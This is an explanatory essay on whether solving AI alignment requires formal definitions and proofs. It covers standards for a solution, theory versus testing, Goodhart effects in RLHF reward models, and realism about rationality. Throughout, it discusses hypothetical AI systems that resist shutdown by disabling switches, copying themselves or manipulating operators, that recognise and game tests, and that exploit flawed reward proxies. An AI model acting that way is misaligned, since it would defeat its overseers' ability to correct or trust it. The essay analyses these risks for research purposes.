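# Whether solving AI alignment requires formal definitions and proofs

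## What would count as a solution, and what would count as formal

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how much mathematics this will take. Some think the hardest parts can be solved only with exact definitions and theorems, most of which nobody has found. Others expect to solve most of the problem incrementally, by testing each generation of systems, fixing the failures, and carrying the methods forward to the next. They disagree partly about facts, such as how well tests predict behaviour, and partly because they use the words "solved" and "formal" to mean different things.

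Most software can easily follow the instruction "let us switch you off", for example, but the instruction is harder to build into a system that plans towards a goal, because the system will usually get further with the goal if it keeps running. Stuart Russell, in a passage that Taylor and colleagues (2016) quote, argued that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing, only because this helps it succeed at its task. Such a system might disable the switch, start a copy of itself elsewhere, or talk the operator out of pressing the switch. Researchers would prefer a system with the property they call *corrigibility*, which means that it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting it, seeking it out, or manipulating the people in charge.

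### Standards for a solution

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes four conditions for a solution. First, somebody has built superintelligent agents, meaning AI agents far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Second, people can safely use those agents' main capabilities. Third, people have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, whether or not they use it. If the systems could cure cancer and nobody asked them to, this condition would still hold. Fourth, there has been no loss of control, by which he means that AI systems that sought power against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.

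The standard does not require the system to have particular values, so a superintelligence can meet it even if it behaves well partly because its surroundings leave it few ways to behave badly. Carlsmith also distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it (not building superintelligent agents, as was the case when he wrote) and from handling it (building them, but using them only for limited work such as mathematics).

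An older and much more demanding standard comes from Arbital, a reference site where Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on alignment. Its entry *Omnipotence test for AI safety* imagines that a system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome at will. If the code would then do harm, it has a bug, however unlikely the scenario. The entry compares this to rocket software that would crash if four planets lined up. A competent engineer would fix the fault even if the planets wouldn't line up for another century. The system doesn't have to use unlimited power well to pass the test. It can detect that something strange has happened and suspend itself. But a plan in which programmers watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button fails, because a gain could come faster than they can react. A better design would pause by itself until someone had approved the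 new ability.

In the discussion beneath the entry, one participant objected to a stronger version of the test, which would require safety even if one part of a system became omniscient while the other parts did not. The participant thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious one, and said designers can specify fairly precisely how large a disparity the system needs to survive. Carlsmith objects more broadly to a related standard he calls "complete alignment", which requires a superintelligence to fully share the values its makers would endorse after unlimited reflection. He thinks people came to want this because they assumed that nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence once it was running, and that its goals therefore had to be exactly right at the start, neither of which he takes for granted.

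The standard chosen for a solution affects how strong the case for mathematics is. "Safe whatever the system knows and can do" applies to every possible situation, and no finite set of tests can cover them all. Carlsmith's conditions concern the options that particular systems actually face, so tests can provide some evidence about whether those conditions are met, though it may be weak.

A researcher can also think the problem extremely hard without setting a high standard for a solution. One example is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the theory of alignment since long before large language models. He wrote that by "lethally difficult" he meant that, with the techniques available, the field was not on course to get a system that would almost certainly refrain from killing everyone. He was not referring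 to "provable" alignment or to matching human values exactly.

Carlsmith's definition of "solved" is weaker than the word suggests. A developer who meets it may still be unable to build safely at the far higher levels of capability that technology will eventually permit, or to keep up with a rival who takes no precautions. The definition doesn't require the solution to last, or to protect anyone even in the short run, since another developer's rogue system might already be at large. It does require that the developer have safe, superintelligent help with these further problems. "Largely solved" is looser still, and needs a stated level of capability, duration and failure rate.

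In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, contrasted two paths. In the first, researchers must keep finding techniques good enough to align the next generation of systems as capabilities grow. In the second, they find a solution that scales indefinitely. He sketched four parts of such a solution: a formal theory of alignment, an adequate process for eliciting people's values, techniques for training fully aligned systems, and tools for formally verifying the result. He did not claim to know that either path was feasible.

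### Four rungs, from a concept to a proof

Work that people call "formal", or groundwork for formal work, can aim for four different things: a clear concept, a formal definition, a theorem about an idealised model, and a proof about an actual system.

A clear concept is enough for people to agree about cases. Suppose a system halts when told to, but has already started a copy on another machine. Or suppose it gives the operator an hour of true and well-chosen reasons to wait. Has it let us switch it off? MIRI calls work on such questions *deconfusion*. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares explained it as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His main example is infinity. At ten he wondered what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity is infinity". The best mathematicians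 of 1700 could not have helped him much, but by twenty he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out, and these resolved the puzzle. Deconfusion produced mathematics in that case, but it does not have to. Soares also recalls that in 1998 serious people arguing about AI risk would say that "we could just unplug it", and he credits later writers with clearing up much of the confusion. The book he recommends for this, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is mostly ordinary prose.

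A formal definition states a concept in mathematics, exactly enough that whether something falls under it no longer depends on judgment. For example, if a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations, we could call a policy obedient if it assigns "halt" to every history that contains a press of the switch. This definition is exact but wrong, because it counts a policy as obedient even if the policy begins by cutting the wire so that no press ever enters its history. Taylor and colleagues write that naive attempts to define a satisfactory objective formally tend, on inspection, to reward behaviour that nobody intended.

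With a better definition, a mathematician could try to prove a theorem about an idealised model. The model might contain one agent with a known goal and one switch whose signal always arrives, and the theorem might show that an agent of a certain design never gains by interfering with the switch. Researchers have been attempting theorems of roughly this kind since at least 2015, with mixed results. A proof about an actual system would instead concern one particular network with its billions of learned numbers, running on particular machines, and it would have to hold in every situation its assumptions cover.

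A *bridging assumption* is the unproved claim that a real system or person fits the mathematical model a theorem is about. Cryptography offers several examples of such assumptions failing. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) begins with Michael Rabin, who proved in 1979 that an attacker could invert his encryption system only if the attacker could factor a certain large number. The proof guarantees security only if factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack an early version of RSA, another encryption system, using the error messages that follow failed attempts. In some cases attackers can also break a system by analysing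 the power a computer consumes. Rabin's theorem remained true, but real attackers could do and learn things that the formal definition of an attack left out.

For the switch, someone would have to assume that the signal arrives intact and that the operator presses when there is reason to. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the trained network has the goal it has in the equations. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that people who calculate failure rates for real-world systems in advance always treat the results as estimates, never as guarantees. An estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen one per cent of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

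Yudkowsky explained the value of a proof in a 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI reprinted in the 2013 piece. He wrote that a proof doesn't provide certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent, but that if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Ordinary reasoning becomes less reliable as it gets longer. An argument of ten thousand independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing no errors. Yudkowsky had in mind proofs that a machine has checked. Without that check, even a short proof can be wrong. MIRI cites a digital signature scheme from 2007 whose four-page security proof contained an error that went unnoticed until other researchers broke the scheme two years later.

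### Three claims of necessity

People who say that alignment "needs theory" may mean that it needs clearer concepts, formal definitions, or proofs about actual systems. Each claim implies the ones before it, but not the ones after it. Proving a property requires a formal statement of it, and a formal statement is of little use if its author is confused about what it should capture.

Soares argues for clearer concepts. He writes that MIRI's theoretical work is meant to give later developers an unobstructed view of the problem, not to tell them directly how to build an aligned system, and that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". He then leans towards the stronger claim that formal definitions are needed too. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell put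 the same content into three lines, and Soares argues that only then could the field build properly and quickly. The example shows that formalisation speeds up a science and lets people share it, but it supports the stronger claim less than he suggests, because Faraday made his discoveries before the equations existed.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the strongest claim, that alignment needs proofs. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for the purpose, and they expect researchers to open up trained networks and distil what they find into formal representations. In a comment defending the approach, Omohundro wrote that it "is not optional", because any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof, by Gödel's completeness theorem, and because complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. But the theorem guarantees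 a proof only for statements that hold in every model of a given set of axioms, and a property may hold for one real machine without following from any axioms that people have written down about it. The theorem also sets no limit on a proof's length. Omohundro's second reason leaves out repeated testing and repair, which is neither an accident nor a proof, and people dispute whether it is good enough. David Dalrymple (2023) addresses that point more directly in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a programme document for the British research funding agency ARIA. He argues that testing will be too unreliable to certify AI systems because they may anticipate and exploit states of the world beyond human experience.

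One can accept that alignment needs clearer concepts without accepting that it needs formal ones. Someone who has thought hard about the difference between persuading an operator and manipulating one will design better tests of shutdown behaviour, even without equations. Carlsmith also doubts that the concepts must be sharp everywhere. He grants that the line between persuasion and manipulation is tricky, but argues that preventing the flagrant cases "goes a lot of the way" and that borderline cases are often borderline because they are less clearly bad. He allows that some borderline cases may have enormous stakes. For those, people would have to decide in advance what they want, or build systems that can refine human concepts in ways people would approve of.

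These are all claims that formal methods are necessary, not that they are sufficient. MIRI's position in 2013 was that a system with a proof "might work" and a system without one "definitely won't". MIRI also held that nobody could ever be completely sure a formal specification of friendliness (the older term for an AI's being good for people) captured everything people care about. It didn't expect that anyone would have to verify a whole system, and suggested that perhaps only the top layer of control would be suited to proof.

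### Olah's scale of difficulty

How much theory the field needs depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a chart of how hard it might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) later divided the same spectrum more finely.

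In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), Roger Dearnaley tried to quantify the marks using estimates from language models. The figures are therefore rough, and the models' estimates for AI safety varied widely.

| Undertaking | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
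| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

P versus NP stands to the right of Apollo on Olah's chart, yet it has taken a tiny fraction of the labour. Dearnaley guesses that solving it would take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, still far below Apollo's total. He concludes that from Apollo onwards the scale measures how far a problem depends on an advance that money and staff cannot buy, rather than the amount of work. In his view, placing alignment at that end requires believing that much of today's work will not carry over to superintelligence, and that success depends on some abstract discovery which very few people are pursuing or which nobody has yet thought of. The case for theory is strongest there, but Dearnaley finds this view a little implausible, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions, with cryptography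 among the exceptions. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), is also somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but does not rule out that it is as hard as Apollo.

At the steam engine level of difficulty, developers can test their methods on present systems and expect the results to carry over to later ones. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) warns that even this level might prove too hard for governments and companies that do not take the danger seriously. Dearnaley's estimate of the total effort behind the steam engine includes 500 to 1,200 person-years for thermodynamics, a few per cent of the whole, most of it after engines had been running for a century. Thermodynamics supplied exact definitions of concepts such as entropy, and he doubts that anyone could have made engines properly safe without it.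 But engineers made boilers safe with valves, tested materials and inspections, without having to prove theorems about particular boilers. If alignment is similar, it may need formal definitions at some point but never need proofs about actual systems.

Experience so far is a poor guide to which standard is right. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and in the pessimistic ones nobody can control a system much more capable than people. It adds that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In either case, one would expect to see a model today halt in every trial where its operators ask it to.

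## The argument that testing cannot replace theory

If a model halts in every trial, its developers have learned how it behaves in trials. Researchers who want a theory of alignment doubt that this tells anyone much about a far more capable system at large in the world. They have made their case over more than a decade, usually a piece at a time. Put together, it has five premises:

1. A system able to take control from people will face situations unlike any in which its developers tested it.
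2. If it fails in such a situation, people may be unable to correct it.
3. Good test results do not by themselves justify a conclusion about situations unlike the tests.
4. Strong optimisation finds the difference between a vaguely specified target and the one people meant.
5. Only a theory precise enough to derive consequences from can close the gap between the tests and the new situations.

Soares and Fallenstein made an early version of this argument in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which set out MIRI's research agenda. They wrote that with stakes this high, developers need a formal understanding of why a system should behave well in use, not just extensive testing and an intuition that it will keep working elsewhere. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and former software engineer who works on the theory of agents, makes a similar case in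 *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

### New situations and a single try

A system's first real opportunity to take control will differ from every test, because a test that included such an opportunity would carry the real risk. Soares and Fallenstein add that a superintelligent system might find plans beyond its programmers' experience and imagination, which the programmers couldn't test for in advance.

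In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy argued against trying to stay within familiar conditions by building only weak systems. An algorithm that does nothing is perfectly safe, but it doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. She thinks that to defend themselves, people will need AI that models the world and plans better than any human. Those abilities are far outside the data from which a language model learns to imitate people, and she finds it "extremely unclear" whether present algorithms can generalise that far and stay aligned.

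One objection is that developers can increase capabilities gradually. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, they can test it in situations only slightly different from earlier ones.

Soares thinks that at some point a system's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not, a change he calls the "sharp left turn". Kosoy, borrowing from Soares, argues that this would happen because many kinds of search produce capable agents when pushed hard enough, but nothing similar pulls those agents towards human values. The standard example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented birth control once they had culture and science. Soares has reviewed many of his colleagues' proposals, such as training systems to be truthful or dividing the work among narrow systems. He complains that most of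 them assume the sharp left turn will not happen or do not explain how the method would survive it. He thinks nobody knows how to build even a system that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and diamond is much easier to define than truth.

Several colleagues replied that they thought such a jump unlikely and had found no clear argument for expecting it. One critic also doubted the comparison with evolution, because AI developers choose what their systems learn from, and thought human behaviour had carried over rather well from the ancestral world, since people still tell stories, make friends and eat food. So the first premise is hard to deny if it means only that some situations will be new. It rules out step-by-step testing only if those situations arise suddenly, which is much less certain.

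Newness matters more if people can't always repair the damage. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that they can't, because alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time a system operates at a level of ability where misaligned behaviour would kill everyone. Researchers may have had thousands of earlier tries on weaker systems, but they couldn't learn from a failure on this one. Soares and Fallenstein explain how correction might fail. Operators can shut down today's systems and edit their code, but a superintelligent system could acquire other hardware, rewrite itself or create further agents. It would usually have the same reason to do these things as to stop people from using its off switch.

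The claim combines two ideas, that failure at the critical level is final and that developers learn too little from failures below it. Critics mostly dispute the second. In a 2019 forum exchange about proof and testing, a sceptic of proofs argued that a system which works against its operators must at some point have learned that doing so is to its advantage, and that developers could notice it then. The opponent replied that a system might pursue a fairly good proxy for the intended goal, in which case it would look aligned while its abilities were modest and go wrong only once it could find the loopholes. The sceptic conceded that no one could be more than 99 per cent confident that developers would notice in time, but expected them to deploy such systems with less confidence than that, whatever theorists did.

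Developers have been able to correct the failures they have found so far, but in systems that could not have prevented the correction. Yudkowsky already grants that such systems can be corrected. A better test of his claim would be a system strong enough to resist correction a little but too weak to prevent it. People get many relevant tries if systems remain at that stage for a long time, but may get only one if systems pass through it in weeks or conceal what they can do.

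### What a clean test record supports

If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300,000 such tests, that bound is 1 in 100,000. But it applies only to situations that arise in the same way as the tests did. Suppose one situation in a thousand in real use is of a kind that never came up in testing. The system could fail in all of these, which would make its true failure rate about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the bound, and more tests of the same kind would not rule this out.

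The same is true of cars and aircraft, and people still trust them. Sceptics of proof stressed this point in the forum exchanges of 2018 and 2019. They said engineers get most of their confidence from comprehensive and expensive tests, such as crash tests for cars and wind tunnel tests for rockets.

One difference between an aircraft and a capable AI system is that the AI system might recognise a test and have a reason to pass it. Another reply was that the sceptics had misdescribed engineering. One defender of theory knew of no discipline that relies mainly on tests. Engineers start from principles that already lead them to expect a safe design, then test it to catch mistakes, such as mixed-up units, or phenomena they overlooked. They also build in safety factors, for example by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but the defender said nobody knows which quantity to increase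 to give an AI system a similar margin of safety.

Engineers can learn about a full-size aircraft from a small model in a wind tunnel because they know from fluid mechanics which ratios the two airflows must share. Without that knowledge, they would only have a measurement of the model. Kosoy argues that AI researchers are in this position. Without an underlying theory, she writes, it is very hard to be confident how results will carry over to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms. She adds that theory and experiment together can be extremely powerful even when the theory yields no numbers of its own.

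The sceptics answered that people extrapolate all the time without theorems. Someone making a sandwich has never seen the ingredients in exactly that arrangement, and programmers write new code without proving that it works. The defender replied that trial and error is fine when little is at stake or when the task closely resembles many earlier ones. A spacecraft bound for Mars meets neither condition. Predicting the training loss of large AI models falls somewhere in between. Developers do this by fitting curves to results from small models, with rather little theory behind the curves. It is less clear what curve anyone could fit to predict whether a system will resist correction.

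Theory can also fail to extrapolate. One sceptic imagined a designer who assumes that the forces on a bridge will never exceed some value, proves that the bridge will stand, and then sees it fall because of resonance. The defender objected that a real proof for all forces below that value would cover rhythmic ones, and that the designer wouldn't need to think of resonance beforehand because it follows from the equation for a simple oscillator. They were partly talking about different calculations. In a lightly damped structure, with a damping ratio of one per cent, a force at the natural frequency produces fifty times as much movement as a steady force of the same size. A designer who considered only steady forces could produce a valid proof, but it wouldn't cover resonance, which the equations predict only when they are applied to changing forces.

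The sceptics' deeper worry was that a perfect method might not be ready in time. One proposed a puzzle in which a fair coin is tossed 21 times and you must say whether heads or tails came up more often. You can easily build a machine that misreports each toss 1 per cent of the time, or you can try to build a perfect machine, with a 50 per cent chance of finishing it before you need it. The imperfect machine gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time. Trying to build the perfect one gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time, if you guess whenever it isn't ready. The comparison supports rough methods when a deadline is near and errors are independent. It would support them less if a single flaw could corrupt all 21 readings, a kind of failure that defenders of theory fear.

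### Optimising a flawed measure

A test suite is a proxy for what people really want. Goodhart's law describes what happens when somebody optimises a proxy: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How badly this goes depends on the errors in the measure and can vary enormously.

Suppose each option has a true value *V*, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can't see *V*, only a proxy *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an independent error, and we choose the option with the highest *U* out of *n*. In one version, *X* has the same distribution as *V*. In the other, *X* follows a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same mean and standard deviation. This distribution has a heavy tail, which means that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. An error above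 10 happens about once in 10²³ draws under the normal distribution and about once in 4,800 under the heavy-tailed one.

| Number of options | Average true value of the chosen option, normal error | Average true value of the chosen option, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With normally distributed error, a wider search keeps finding better options, though not as good as those it would find without error. With heavy-tailed error, the true value of the chosen option peaks at about 1.3 with a few dozen options, then falls back towards zero, which is what a random choice would give. The winner among a million options scores about 81 on average, and nearly all of that is error. The two cases look the same at ten options, so a developer who had tested only mild optimisation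 would have no warning.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If error and true value are independent, and the error has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then selecting ever more strictly on the proxy brings the expected true value back to its starting average. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

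Their main theorem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's answers, and then train the language model to earn a high reward. Because the reward model has errors, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, hoping that a model close to the original will keep giving answers that the reward model scores accurately. Training aims to maximise E[*U*] − β·KL, where E[*U*] is the average reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the old one. KL is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one.

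The theorem shows that this hope can fail. If the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL, however small, some policy exceeds that reward while staying below that KL. The policy answers almost exactly as the original model does, but very rarely produces an answer with an extremely high reward. Suppose the rewards follow the heavy-tailed distribution from the example, so that one answer in about 4.7 billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this chance to 1 in 100 has an average reward of about 15 at a KL of only 0.17. Raising the chance of a score above 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 also gives an average of about 15, at a KL below 0.003. If the rewards were normally distributed, an average of 15 would need a KL of at least 112.5. The true value of the answers hardly changes if its own tail is light, because nearly all the answers are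 the same as before.

To prove this, Kwa and colleagues assume only that each generation step adds a word or part of a word to the text in a predictable way, and that the reward depends on the finished text. Both assumptions fit language models well. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training, in which case the true value could grow too. More reassuringly, they also prove that if error and value are independent and both have light tails, and the value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value as high as one likes.

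To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text a model reads), and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The results mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The best input from the search was no use to a cheating policy, because producing it one per cent of the time would require a KL of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out a heavy tail at higher rewards.

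The light tails were encouraging, but Kwa and colleagues knew of an earlier experiment in which optimising small reward models too hard made the answers worse. They think this happened because error and value are not independent in practice. A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error now has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true value, yet strict selection on the proxy drives the true value to zero, because the highest scores all go to mediocre options with large positive errors.

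So the fourth premise is true of some proxies and false of others. Developers can also change the proxy. A reward with an upper limit can't produce the runaway policies in the theorem, but the limit has drawbacks. For instance, an automated stock trader with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Developers can also optimise less hard, as in the upper rows of the table, but they can't always control how hard a system optimises once it makes its own plans.

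### Whether only theory can close the gap

If all four premises so far are true, tests alone are not enough, but it doesn't yet follow that people should add theory to them. Soares and Fallenstein argue for that step with the example of chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, since neither player's next move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that would search the tree of all possible continuations. The tree is far too large for anyone to build such a player, but the description gave people a way to say what a practical program approximates and why a shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein want a similarly exact account of the problem that an intelligent system is meant to solve, and later an account of why a particular system should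 solve it. They accept that practice has often come before theory, but claim that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

The chess example has limits. Everybody already agreed on what checkmate was, but people have no agreed definition of a good outcome from an AI system. People also can't tell from Shannon's tree how strong a particular program is. They find that out by having it play, which is safe because losing a game does no harm.

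Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) illustrates the case for studying idealised problems. Its characters live in a world with aircraft but without calculus or a theory of gravity, and some of them want to go to the Moon. A researcher is working out how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle the Earth without landing. A visitor asks why she doesn't improve the engines and steering instead, since nobody plans to travel by cannonball. She answers that nobody could say which way to point a rocket even if the Earth were a perfect sphere with no air. If people can't solve the problem even without the practical difficulties, they are missing something more basic than engineering.

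The analogy assumes that there is something like Newton's mechanics to find, and other sciences offer precedents both for and against. It also leaves out the course corrections that real Moon missions relied on during flight. Navigators need theory to work out these corrections, but their first aim doesn't have to be perfect. People can correct an AI system in the same way only if it lets them, so the analogy depends on the claim that they get a single try.

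Kosoy gives three reasons why a mathematical theory of agents is necessary. The first resembles Yudkowsky's point about long arguments. Every step in a chain of plausible steps is open to doubt, whereas a proof leaves only the model's assumptions in doubt, and people must still check those against the real system. The second is the point about extrapolating from data. The third is that theory improves even informal thinking. An engineer who understands heat, work and entropy will reason better about engines, even without calculating anything.

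She also argues more broadly that any basic question about intelligent agency matters for alignment. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect people from other AI, and an AI that has it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large effect that nobody has allowed for will usually make you miss. Much of this depends on how small the target is. In a forum discussion of Soares's views, one critic thought that the way people learn their values is a better guide to AI than evolution is. One objection was that brain architecture and reward circuitry hardly vary from one person to another, whereas developers would have to find the equivalents for an AI. The reply was that people blind from birth still grow up with human values, so the formation of values can't be very delicate. But those people still have human brains,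 so the example doesn't show how far a system built differently can learn human values from what people have written. Kosoy told Petillo that training on human data probably helps, but that nobody knows what conditions make a system generalise well from it.

Critics of the final premise mostly object to the word "only". They argue that people could instead contain a system, watch it, raise its abilities slowly, have several systems check one another, or hand the problem to AI systems that do research. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this last idea and accepted it for many tasks, but thought it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what that task is. They say that someone with probability theory could ask a machine for better approximations to ideal reasoning under uncertainty, while someone without it could ask only for "good ways to revise how confident you are"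 and would have trouble judging the answer.

Some of the evidence for theory counts against relying on it. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillator, instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They use it to show that a search can find solutions outside a simplified model. But a theorem about the simplified circuit would not have covered the radio either, and the experimenters found it only by testing the physical board.

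### Understanding or proof

In the forum exchanges, defenders of theory also stated most clearly how much of it they wanted. One held that people are probably doomed without proofs, but that the proofs themselves play a minor part. Their absence would be a sign that nobody understood the system well enough to predict whether it was safe. The defender gave the example of a program that sorts lists. To prove that it always returns a sorted list, you use the idea that a list is sorted if each item is in the right order with the next, rather than checking every possible list. You already needed that idea to write the program. The defender expected that once people understand what alignment is, a team of experts could add the proof in a year or two.

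The sceptic in that exchange doubted that alignment has a central insight of this kind. Like Carlsmith, the sceptic thought that people could reliably identify extreme cases of something like deception without a clean definition. If so, testing for extreme cases would be easy, but proving that they never occur would still be very hard.

Another defender of proofs argued that a rough argument is enough to show that a system may be dangerous, but switching it on requires much stronger evidence because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. This defender asked for a short list of assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together rule out catastrophe. The proofs could establish supporting claims, such as a limit on the size of a learning system's errors, and didn't have to show that "the AI will do good".

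The five premises support the demand for understanding much better than the demand for proof. If tests can't cover the situations that matter, people need a reason they can understand and examine to expect good behaviour there. The premises don't require that reason to be a proof about one particular network, and crash tests and wind tunnels show that in engineering it usually isn't. The work on reward models is closer to what the argument supports. Researchers used mathematics to identify the tail of the error distribution as worth measuring, then measured it and found it mostly harmless. The remaining failures pointed to an assumption of independence that did not hold.

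The argument depends mainly on two of its premises. The first is that failure may be final. If people could always recover from failure, they could discover the gaps by trial and error, and theory would save time and prevent damage but would not be indispensable. The second, that only theory can close the gap, is the weakest step. Even if the first four premises are true, some mixture of caution and informal understanding could be good enough. It is also possible that nothing would be good enough in the time available, in which case the conclusion would be to stop building such systems. MIRI has moved in that direction. Kosoy told Petillo that the institute had turned to outreach and policy because it no longer expected to have time to develop the theory. She disagrees about the time, and says that regulation or delay would only raise the question of what people would use the extra time for.

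## Whether the concepts of alignment can be made precise

Extra time would help theorists only if there is something exact for them to find. A theorem that an agent never deceives its operators needs definitions of "agent" and "deceive", and people have used both words for centuries without exact definitions. People also used "momentum" loosely until physicists found that collisions conserve mass times velocity. Theorists may find similarly exact definitions of agency, values and honesty, or these concepts may be more like the concept of a game. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that chess, football and patience share no single feature, only overlapping similarities, like the members of a family.

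### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named the first view "realism about rationality". People have argued about it ever since, and *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that maps the debate, notes that they don't even agree on what the disagreement is.

Ngo contrasted momentum, which a short equation can define, with evolutionary fitness. Biology makes little sense without fitness, but nobody can write a short equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of simpler traits, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Realists about rationality think intelligence is more like momentum. They find it natural that there is an ideal theory of decision, or that contradictory preferences are bad even if they never lead to harm. Ngo was sceptical of this view, mostly because intelligence is so messy in people,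 animals and neural networks. We often predict people well by treating them as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. He asked whether extending that model to a far more intelligent agent is like using Newton's physics near the speed of light, where it needs correcting, or like applying a caveman's intuitions to outer space, where they are useless.

Several people replied that fitness was a poor example, because biologists do have exact theories that use it. In the simplest form of the Price equation, the average value of an inherited trait changes in one generation by Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of offspring, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Cov is the covariance. Suppose half the beetles in a population are green and have three offspring each, while the rest are brown and have one. The covariance is 0.5 and the average is 2, so the green share rises by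 0.25, from 50 to 75 per cent. The theory is exact, and its inputs come from counting beetles, without any need to know why green ones do better. A theory of agents could similarly give exact results about how an agent should act given its goals, while taking the messy goals of actual people as an input.

Another reply compared the human brain to the coastline of Africa. No simple equation describes that coastline, but a fairly simple theory describes which coastlines a planet can have. On this view, a human brain is also one arbitrary example, and a theory of intelligence would describe the range of possible minds. A critic answered that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and faster methods that take about *n*^2.8 or *n*^2.4 steps are progressively more complicated. The reply was that mathematicians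 could still understand the problem, either by finding the best possible exponent or by proving that improvements need ever longer algorithms. That seems right, but it would help alignment less than it helps mathematics, because developers have to deal with one particular network, and a theory of all possible minds might be little help in understanding it.

Rohin Shah argued that a theory of rationality might exist and still be useless for safety. The wiki page divides his argument into three premises: people can rarely use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it, real AI systems are at least two levels above mathematical theories of rationality, and those theories will always be imprecise. He gave the example of a programmer who writes "x + y" in Python and can forget about the circuits underneath, because the result is practically always the sum. In another of his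 examples, people can build a search engine on many such layers only because each is so reliable.

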